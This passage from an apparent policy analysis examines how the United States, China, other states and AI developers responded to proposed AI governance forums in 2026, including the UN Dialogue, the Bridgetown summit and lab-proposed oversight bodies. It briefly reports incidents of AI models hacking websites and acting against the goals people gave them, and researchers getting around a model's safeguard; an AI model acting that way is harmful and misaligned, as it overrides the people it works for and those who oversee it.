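This was a modest delegation, but not an insult. The EU's statement came from Roberto Viola, a senior civil servant at the European Commission, and China's from an ambassador. Governments also differ in how freely they give out titles, so rank is only a rough measure of how seriously they take a meeting. Strickland's speech may be more informative. A government that considers a forum illegitimate could have sent someone to sit silently or repeat the objection. Strickland instead promoted American policy,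 which suggests that Washington saw some value in having the audience.

For most of the other countries, Geneva was valuable because they had no other forum for discussing AI. Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If CADE's count of 163 delegations is right, that is about two-thirds of the participants. In terms of the attendance rule, these countries have no outside option, so nearly all they could gain from talks depends on the forum. The United States and China, by contrast, can get a meeting about AI with almost anyone.

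Participants in a policy discussion later that month were divided about the result, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that names no one. Several were cautiously positive, and more than one thought that this was the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and were unsure where it could lead, partly because the UN was about to change its leadership. They also noticed that the Assembly had given the panel three years but had authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. The Dialogue can continue after May 2027 only if governments consent to it again.

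### Bridgetown

On 23 November the UN and the government of Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that the summit was a response to growing concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

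Barbados, the host, builds no frontier models and is on neither side of the rivalry between the United States and China, which makes it a very neutral host. Gill wanted a venue that would broaden a debate usually centred on the countries with the most advanced systems, and did not present Barbados as a go-between for the two powers. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, also had strong opinions about what developers owe their customers. She thought a frontier lab should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, and called this "a condition of the sale".

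The organisers kept the formal stakes low by planning no negotiated outcome and leaving out military uses of AI. They expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News article from three days before the summit. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* cites another advance UN notice that put the number at more than 250. People could also attend online, which may explain the difference.

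The UN expected an unnamed "senior diplomat" from the United States and experts from China. This was a plan, so it is weaker evidence than the record of Geneva, where delegates from both countries spoke. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no Chinese participant. A Chinese state news agency would normally mention a senior Chinese official at a UN summit, so the omission hints that none attended.

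If the plan held, China sent an ambassador in July and experts in November. This could reflect declining interest, or just that the summit was organised at short notice on a Caribbean island. Sending experts also suits a cautious government, because they can listen and argue without committing it to anything. The Soviet Union got similar flexibility in 1958 by calling its delegation a team of scientists, although it included a senior diplomat. The American change is harder to interpret, because a senior diplomat may outrank a White House adviser but is probably further from the people who make AI policy.

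Some countries sent politicians both times. The United Arab Emirates, for example, sent one minister of state to Geneva and another to Bridgetown. The second, Noura Al Kaabi, talked about AI education and the Falcon models her country has developed, including one for the Emirati dialect. A country that wants recognition as an AI power has good reason to send a minister to a UN summit, whatever it thinks of the summit's proposals.

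### What the Bridgetown call asks for

The hosts ended the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request is that UN members start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres wanted countries to agree on safety measures and standards, test models in similar ways and require a minimum of transparency. He also wanted independent bodies to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and he called for help for countries that could not do all this alone.

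The call also includes a request for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants suggested that countries in the same region could share pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Berliner Zeitung points out that the declaration names no donors.

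Guterres's request to states is vague. He told reporters that the call was for them to "begin discussions", but he also asked them to develop the AI risk management framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. A deadline commits governments to negotiate, which is much more than starting a discussion requires of them. Gill said that the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own national systems.

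The parts of the framework would also affect a target party very differently. Common terms and tests would be mildly inconvenient at worst. The greater openness Guterres wants about serious incidents and near misses would demand more, because only developers and their governments know about many of these. It would involve the fourth step of acceptance, supplying information, which the UN's AI forums have so far hardly required. Independent oversight of advanced models would demand the most. An overseer that examined a specific model and published its conclusions would be making findings about a named company, and it would be a tribunal if it also judged whether the company had followed agreed rules.

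The United States called a panel that reviews published research an overreach, so it is hard to imagine it accepting that kind of oversight from the UN. But it does not object to testing itself. Tanner and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had made earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June set up a separate voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The US government's willingness to let an American body examine its companies' models suggests that a forum's composition matters to it here at least as much as its mandate, although its public objection was only about mandate.

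UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in his opening speech for comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Under such an arrangement, national bodies could do the testing, and the UN would mainly help them understand one another's results. How this fits with independent oversight is unclear, since a government testing its own national champion has an interest in the result.

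The Berliner Zeitung calls the declaration a political appeal and says it is still unclear who will officially support it. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that neither country supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Gill is a credible source on this point because he helped organise the summit and would presumably have liked to report the opposite.

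The hosts issued the call in their own name, and no state had to sign it or vote on it in Bridgetown, so the missing commitments are not quite refusals. This spared the United States and China the embarrassment of refusing, but it also means nobody knows whether they would have refused.

### The record, step by step

Put together, the two leading AI powers' behaviour towards the UN's forums looks like this:

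| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Let the founding resolution pass; voted against the panel's members | Spoke in favour of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Attendance | Geneva; expected in Bridgetown | Geneva; expected in Bridgetown |
| Level of delegate | A White House adviser, then reportedly a senior diplomat | An ambassador, then reportedly experts |
| Information | Little or no demand for it | Little or no demand for it |
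| Use of the output | No known commitment to the Bridgetown call | No known commitment to the Bridgetown call |

China and the United States differ less than their speeches suggest. China has been much friendlier to the UN (first row), but so far neither country has visibly changed its conduct because of anything the UN's forums produced (last row).

It is fairly safe to conclude that a government can publicly reject a forum's mandate and still attend, since a single example is enough to show that this happens. Criticism from a major power is therefore not a sufficient reason to abandon plans for a forum. But attendance at these meetings is weak evidence that a government would also attend a forum that could publish findings about its companies, because the meetings required almost nothing of those who came.

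The record can't separate the effect of a forum's mandate from that of its composition either. The Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit had similar powers and were both open to a wide range of countries, so they differed too little to compare. The best comparison is between the panel and the Dialogue. The United States voted against the members of the panel, which makes findings, but attended the Dialogue, which doesn't make any. This fits the theory that parties fear findings, but the American representative described both bodies as overreach, and the Assembly held no separate vote on the Dialogue in February that the United States could have opposed.

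Outside events make trends hard to interpret. Gill's count of speeches shows that alarm about AI rose sharply between February and November. If American diplomats were more willing to attend a UN summit by the end of the year, the hacking incidents may have persuaded them, rather than the summit's design.

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can also discuss AI without the UN. Their officials did so in Geneva in May 2024, after years of unofficial talks between experts from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The official talks then stopped, and Tech Policy Press reported before President Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing that they had not resumed, although the experts had kept meeting.

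In September 2026 the United States and China went further than before. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference is minor, but a chair would have had to settle it, and with no third party present each side could use the name it preferred.

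The United States and China may also want different things from the talks. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the aim as keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, has talked more broadly about the two countries competing to be safer. Bessent's aim is easier for two rivals to share, because they can agree that criminals should not have their best models without accepting limits on their own developers.

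Bessent has been hostile to letting anyone but the United States set the rules. After Senator Bernie Sanders held an event where two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, argued for involving the UN, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China. Direct talks with Beijing are compatible with this view because they set no standard unless the United States agrees to it, whereas a UN framework might acquire some authority without American consent.

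The attendance rule gives a rough idea of how direct talks could affect the UN's chances. In the earlier example, a party with good direct talks refused even a forum with parity, because it would have gained 5 and lost 6 by attending. If the forum's mandate bars findings, the party still gains 5 but loses only 2.25, so it attends. If the ban also reduces the chance of agreement from 0.2 to 0.05, the gain falls to 2.75, which is still just enough for the party to attend. A party with a good outside option may therefore attend weak forums and refuse stronger ones.

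So far, the United States and China have behaved roughly this way. They attended the Geneva forum, which had no power to judge them, and neither is known to have committed to a framework with independent oversight. But the United States objected to the panel seven months before the September agreement, when it had no regular official dialogue with China on AI, so that agreement can't explain its objection. The outside option probably reinforced an existing reluctance.

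Direct talks and neutral forums can also help each other. The meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua contributed to the official meeting in 2024, although they involved one institution from each side and no neutral party. This is weak evidence against the idea that rivals need a neutral host to start talking, and better evidence that unofficial experts can be useful when officials are not ready to meet.

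If the United States and China dealt only with each other, other countries would lose the most, because an incident channel between them would not warn a country such as Barbados. Gill quoted World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Low-income countries would gain more than the United States or China from a shared system for reporting incidents, but those two countries would have to supply most of the information.

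### Rival groups of willing countries

China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

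Twenty-nine countries is a respectable start, but more than 160 UN members have not signed. Some may be avoiding China's organisation, while others may be waiting to see what it does or may have domestic procedures to complete first. The organisation clearly lacks a neutral host, because China would be both a target party and the host of the headquarters. China can therefore accept it easily, but the United States is very unlikely to, given what Bessent has said about other countries setting the standard.

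The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of using AI to promote growth. Neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese organisation has to persuade both the United States and China, so each can grow quickly while doing little to bring the two countries together.

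Membership of these groups could have led China to see the leaders of the Geneva Dialogue as aligned with the United States. El Salvador and the EU joined Pax Silica at the end of June, and ten days later the Dialogue opened with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, an EU member, as its Co-Chairs. China still sent its ambassador and praised the UN. This fits Gent and Shannon's argument that neutrality matters less when a third party has little power, although China may also have thought that a supply chain agreement was irrelevant to AI governance talks.

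In September, during the General Assembly's annual week of leaders' speeches, Norway and Finland issued a call for control of frontier AI models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed it, according to Global Issues. Participants in Bridgetown urged countries to support an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, presumably the same one. A separate call from a French-hosted summit also had signatures from developers.

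Gill says the leading models come from a few labs in the United States or China. If so, at least 30 of the 32 states have no such lab to control. They gave up little by signing, and their signatures aren't evidence of whether the countries with the labs would accept restrictions. The signatures could still matter later, much as support from eight countries outside the two blocs helped make a partial nuclear test ban respectable in 1962. But those eight countries sat on a committee with the Americans and the Soviets, and signing doesn't give a state a place in any negotiations.

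Supporters of the Norwegian-Finnish and Bridgetown calls will have several chances to build on them in 2027. The UN Dialogue meets in New York in May, Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June, and Britain hosts the G20 in Manchester towards the end of the year. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

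The United States and China both belong to the G20, but Barbados and most of the countries that first discussed AI in Geneva do not. A small group of powerful states might find agreement easier, as three nuclear powers did in Moscow in 1963. Having more than one venue also gives the two countries more bargaining power, because each can hold back in New York if it expects better terms in Manchester.

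## How AI developers have responded to proposed bodies

AI companies have less freedom than the United States or China to wait for a better forum, because governments can regulate them whether or not they attend. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed a body for frontier AI. Two of the proposed bodies could eventually have kept a company's model off the American market, which no UN forum could do. But the same companies joined several groups with almost no power over them, so it is hard to tell how much outside judgment they would accept.

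Their proposals came just after the US government showed it could act without any forum. On 12 June Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government order barring foreign nationals from using them. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the government was overreacting. Restoring access took two weeks, according to TechCentral, in a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules or protocol. A developer deciding whether to support a new body therefore had to compare it with a government that could already act quickly.

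### What the heads of the labs proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the body with the most power. TechCentral reports that in a June essay he argued for a federal agency with legal authority to block unsafe models. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Government officials would judge the developers, and a developer could not ignore a decision it disagreed with the way China ignored the South China Sea award.

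Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a convening body. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, he asked for an "international forum" that would set testing standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI impartially, and help countries cooperate, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). In July he wrote in the Financial Times that the United States should lead it. The forum's experts would presumably assess models, but it is unclear whether they would name individual models or what would happen after a bad assessment. American leadership could make the analysis look less impartial, since many of the models it reviewed would come from American companies.

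In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the most detailed plan. His standards body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government oversight. The leading AI companies would pay for the body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, and people from industry, government and the open-source community would hold the rest. The body would evaluate frontier models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

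Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily hand over their models for up to 30 days before release, which is not much more than the June executive order already asked of them. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues point out, whereas Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory for the US market once they had proved reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* reports that he also thought the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough.

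The body Hassabis proposed would start as a voluntary reviewer and become something close to a tribunal. Parties often fear such a change, but he announced it in advance, so a developer could decide at the start whether to accept the final mandate. The plan is less reassuring about leaks. If industry representatives on the board could see a developer's unreleased model, that developer might worry more about leaks to rivals than about failing the tests.

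Other companies reacted warmly to Hassabis's plan. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called it important, and Altman called it thoughtful. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is the only major frontier lab outside the industry's own safety group, called it "a good starting point for discussions". It probably helped that Hassabis had shown his ideas to nearly every major lab before he published them. In praising the plan, however, none of them committed to handing over a model.

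### A standards authority without the government

By September the companies had apparently given up on federal backing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Stan relays a report by The Information that relied on unnamed sources and that her outlet had not verified. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

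The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. If this is right, it was the government, not the developers, that weakened the plan. The loss of federal oversight matters because FINRA's power comes from a law requiring American brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI authority without such a law could expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models.

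| Proposal | Who would judge | Whose models | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | US government officials | Those of frontier developers | The agency could block the model |
| Altman's forum | Experts in a US-led international body | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with a majority of independent experts | Those of all frontier developers, including Chinese ones | None in law at first, then exclusion from the US market |
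| Standards Authority | A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up, and perhaps auditors it certifies | Presumably those of its members | Not yet set out |

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary arrangements can work. He argues that international financial standards succeeded because ignoring them carried penalties, and that without penalties the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also worries that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments look busy. This criticism applies to the Standards Authority and to the first stage of Hassabis's plan, but not to Amodei's agency.

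### What others offered the developers

Most of the invitations that developers received from governments and UN agencies were for much weaker arrangements than those Amodei and Hassabis proposed. At the Évian summit, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, joined G7 leaders for a working lunch, along with the heads of several smaller labs. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, described the consensus as "we need something". The companies' attendance is not surprising, since the lunch gave them access to seven powerful governments and took only an afternoon.

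The AI for Good Global Commission, which started work in July, is equally safe for AI developers. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Tanner and colleagues report that its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. A commission on internet access has little reason to criticise a developer's safety testing. Anthropic sent a co-founder to the commission but its chief executive to Évian, which may indicate that it considered Évian more useful.

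On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, in Paris and by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Global Issues reported on 20 November that Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had mentioned a French-hosted call supported by 17 states and 10 developers, which was almost certainly the Paris Call.

The published lists of signatories don't match his figures or each other. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out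 Sakana AI.

The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Dutch may therefore have counted every attending country as a signatory, or three governments may have signed late. The call stayed open to new supporters, so the number of states could have reached 17 by 20 November. The wording also varied slightly. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

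Some of the developers' promises in the Paris Call are firmer than others. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. But they support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which might let a company carry on as before. All the signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so how much this promise requires depends on whether those authorities set any. The call leaves oversight to them and creates no new body to check on the companies.

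*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak. The United States did not sign it, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed anyway, but Google and Meta did not. Google's absence is odd because Hassabis had proposed much stricter oversight only four months earlier. Google may have objected to a detail of the text or preferred to wait for the US government, but its reasons are not public.

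Google and Meta did sign an American agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The other four companies were Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

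The auditor is the closest thing in the accord to outside judgment, but its powers are unclear. If a company chooses its own auditor and the auditor reports privately to the board, the company controls both who judges it and who hears the result. If the auditor could publish a critical report, it would be making findings, and the accord would be a bigger concession than the Paris Call. In either case, the accord gives the auditor no legal power to stop a release. The planned Standards Authority might also certify auditors for this kind of work, in which case the companies would have set up the body that approves their auditors.

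| Company | Évian lunch | AI for Good Commission | Paris Call | White House accord | Testing agreement with the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | – | No | Yes | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

A dash means only that the company is not among the published names, and the lists for Évian and the Commission are incomplete. In November the organisers of the Bridgetown summit also expected AI industry leaders to attend, but did not name their companies.

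### Two readings of the record

Developers may accept judgment from a body that they help to design, but the evidence is mixed. Hassabis's consultations and the Standards Authority both fit this explanation well. However, five leading developers have also agreed to let a US government body test their models, and Congress, not Anthropic, would write the law for Amodei's agency. Helping with the design also doesn't guarantee acceptance, since seed companies helped choose the scientists for the agricultural assessment and then walked out over the drafts.

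A more cynical reading is that developers accept only bodies that cannot bind them. Everything in the table above is consistent with this, including the testing agreements, which are voluntary. Amodei's proposal is evidence against it, because a company that wanted only non-binding bodies would not need to ask for one that could block its own models. The second stage of Hassabis's plan is weaker evidence against it, because someone would first have to decide that the voluntary stage had worked.

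A cynic could reply that Amodei was asking for something he was unlikely to get. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Suppose a working regulator would set a developer back 40 points through delays and bad publicity, on the arbitrary scale of the attendance rule, and praising the idea would gain it 3 points in goodwill. If its praise makes the regulator only five percentage points more likely, the expected loss is 2 points, so the developer gains by endorsing the regulator. Once the regulator exists, a developer that submits to it loses the full 40 points.

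Developers may also have selfish reasons to want a strong regulator. It would bind their competitors, and a company that already tests carefully would lose less from compulsory testing than a careless rival. After June, Anthropic also had good reason to prefer published rules to a sudden export order. Staying outside a forum had not protected it from judgment, which makes its support for an agency easier to believe. A new body might not fully protect it either. TechCentral notes that under Hassabis's plan the government would keep its export-control powers, so it could still shut down a model that had passed every test.

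There is some evidence that companies sign commitments more readily than they keep them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers made safety commitments, including one to publish a framework for managing severe risks. An undated table in EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits* lists 17 signatories, six of which had not published a framework. This is a secondary source, and some of the six may have published one since, but it is a poor result for a promise that mainly required writing a document.

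Both readings are probably partly right. Leading American developers let outsiders examine their models when those outsiders cannot block a release. Some say they would accept a body that could block one, provided it is American and also covers their rivals. The developers' actions support only the first claim. Better evidence for the second would be a developer holding back a model because a body it had voluntarily joined told it to. The delays of 2026 do not count, because Anthropic and OpenAI postponed wide releases under pressure from the US government.

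### Chinese developers

Much less is known about the Chinese companies. None appears on either published list for the Paris Call, and neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu, two of the leading Chinese labs, has a known public position on the call or on the American proposals. This is weak evidence that they refused, especially as it is unclear whether anyone invited them. Zhipu is the only Chinese developer listed as signing the Seoul commitments in 2024, so Chinese labs do not reject every international text. It is also one of the six without a published framework.

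Hassabis wanted to test Chinese models too but did not explain how he would obtain them. A Chinese lab would have to submit its unreleased model to a body funded by its American competitors and backed by the US government. The only penalty for refusing would be losing access to the US market, which matters little to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Altman's forum would have a similar problem because of its American leadership. The G7 setting was no more attractive to Chinese labs, since Macron said at Évian that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes.

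Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, also disagrees with the American labs about what makes AI safe. He argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, and he released his company's latest model openly. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a body that wanted to judge Zhipu's models would have to do so before release, when it would most need the company's cooperation.

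## Which designs of a frontier AI forum the parties would accept

A frontier AI forum would need things that only a few parties can supply, such as access to a model before its release or a quick warning when one breaks into somebody's computers. Whether they would supply them depends on the forum's design. Here are four possibilities:

| Design | Composition | Mandate | Host | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
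| UN findings body | Experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Investigate incidents and publish findings that name the developer | The UN in Geneva | UN budget and voluntary contributions |
| Closed technical talks | Equal American and Chinese delegations, with a chair from a third country | Compare testing methods and exchange warnings; publish only what both sides approve | Switzerland or Singapore | Each side pays for its own delegation, and the host pays for the venue |
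| Scientists' dialogue | Researchers from both countries and elsewhere, none representing a government | Discuss risks and perhaps issue a joint statement | Switzerland or Singapore | Donors that favour neither country |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen people from around the world | Discuss how fast frontier AI should advance and within what limits | The UN as convener | Public money |

The UN findings body is hypothetical, though Guterres's request for independent oversight of advanced models could lead to something like it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed the citizens' assembly, and the table combines details from two of her essays.

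The next table gives each party's most likely response. "Observed" means the party has already responded this way to a very similar forum. "Inferred" means its objections or conduct elsewhere point to this response, and "unknown" means the evidence could support either answer.

| Design | United States | China | Developers | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN findings body | Refuses (inferred) | Praises the UN but withholds information (inferred) | Supply little (inferred) | Mostly support it (inferred) |
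| Closed technical talks | Agrees to talks (observed); accepts a chair (unknown) | Agrees to talks (observed); accepts a chair (unknown) | Americans advise their government (inferred); Chinese (unknown) | Some offer to host, others resent their exclusion (inferred) |
| Scientists' dialogue | Lets researchers attend (observed) | Lets researchers attend (observed) | Let staff attend (observed) | Host and send researchers (observed) |
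| Citizens' assembly | Ignores it (inferred) | Keeps its distance (inferred) | Run their own consultations (observed); accept an independent assembly (unknown) | Unknown |

The safest of these inferences is that the United States would refuse a UN body that makes findings. It voted against appointing the members of a UN panel that cannot investigate anyone. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. China is harder to predict because it praises the UN. But it did not take part in the South China Sea arbitration, even though it had joined the treaty that provided for it, so it probably would not let a UN body judge Chinese developers either.

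An American developer might not be free to cooperate. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and a UN body would employ many foreign nationals. The other states have the least to lose. More than a hundred of them voted for the panel's members, though the panel is a much weaker body.

### Closed talks, with or without a chair

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, so they have already accepted equal delegations and closed doors. On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to discuss how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. He also wanted a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but did not say whether it was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). A week later neither government had said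 publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, as Rediff notes in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's but does not include a military commitment.

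Better preparation might have helped the Geneva talks of May 2024. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. A chair who had circulated an agenda and both delegate lists in advance would have noticed the mismatch. A chair could also have asked the two sides to agree on a record before they left.

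However, the published advice on these talks does not include a chair. Singer wants the two governments to start with methods for testing models, such as organising a "red team" that tries to make a model misbehave. He would keep some things secret, including the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into their models, and wants the US government to work closely with developers so that nobody gives away intellectual property by accident. He also rejects trading chips for safety promises, and this refusal might remove China's main reason for coming. He thinks China has become more interested in extreme risks since 2024, and cites the tests for them that Shanghai AI Lab has developed.

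Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes a more ambitious plan, with two-day meetings every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, which would provide the venue but not run the meetings. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the two sides and attend at least twice a year, because earlier dialogues were left to officials who could not make decisions. Working groups would continue between meetings, and the two sides would discuss the most sensitive subjects through confidential or classified channels. Companies would advise their governments but not negotiate for them.

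Bishop's first priority is to keep AI from causing an accidental nuclear war, so he wants the Chinese military and security ministries to attend. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise nearly the opposite. They suggest that organizers consider avoiding the topic of military AI because it encourages each side to see the other's gain as its own loss. But they were writing about unofficial meetings of scientists, who cannot promise anything about nuclear weapons. Bishop's agenda makes more sense for officials, although participants will probably find it harder to share technical details with generals in the room.

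Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a chair is therefore a guess. They need one less than most rivals do, as Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 in each other's countries. A facilitator might be easier to accept. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators supply relevant facts and point out when participants are talking past each other, and that organisers prepare a glossary of AI terms in both languages. A facilitator with these tasks and no right to publish a summary would be hard to mistake for a judge. But the United States might not accept even that, because its own officials at the Nile talks went quickly from observing to writing a draft.

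### Geneva or Singapore

Guest and colleagues recommended Singapore and Switzerland in 2023 because both had fairly good relations with the United States and China. Singapore's position has since become more awkward. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licences, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Analysts told CNA that the curbs could strain relations between Washington and Beijing (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

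This gives Singapore its own stake in a dispute that China may want to raise at AI talks. Singapore could still host them, since neither power has objected to it and scientists from both countries have met there. But a Singaporean chair would have to avoid looking resentful of the licences or eager to get them.

Geneva has the stronger record. It hosted the official talks of 2024 and the UN Dialogue of 2026, and Switzerland will hold an AI summit there in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Russia refuses to negotiate in Switzerland, but it is not a target party here. If Beijing or Washington objected to one city, the other city could probably replace it within weeks, but a dispute over the chair would take longer to resolve.

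### Scientists who represent nobody

An unofficial dialogue is the easiest design to accept because governments only have to let their scientists travel, without formally accepting the forum. Guest and colleagues recommend mostly technical participants who speak for themselves, non-partisan funding, and secrecy about who said what. The organisers might also keep some participants' names secret, which would make it easier for nervous people to attend but might reduce the meeting's credibility. People from third countries could improve the discussion and its reputation, since a meeting with only American and Chinese participants looks more like a contest.

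Risks remain even if the meeting is secret. Politicians may accuse participants of dealing with an adversary, or of conducting foreign policy without permission. A company may not let its staff attend if it fears they will reveal how to build more powerful models. For this reason, Guest and colleagues would discourage participants from sharing technical specifics and steer the discussion towards concepts. That makes the meeting safer for developers but less useful for testing a real model.

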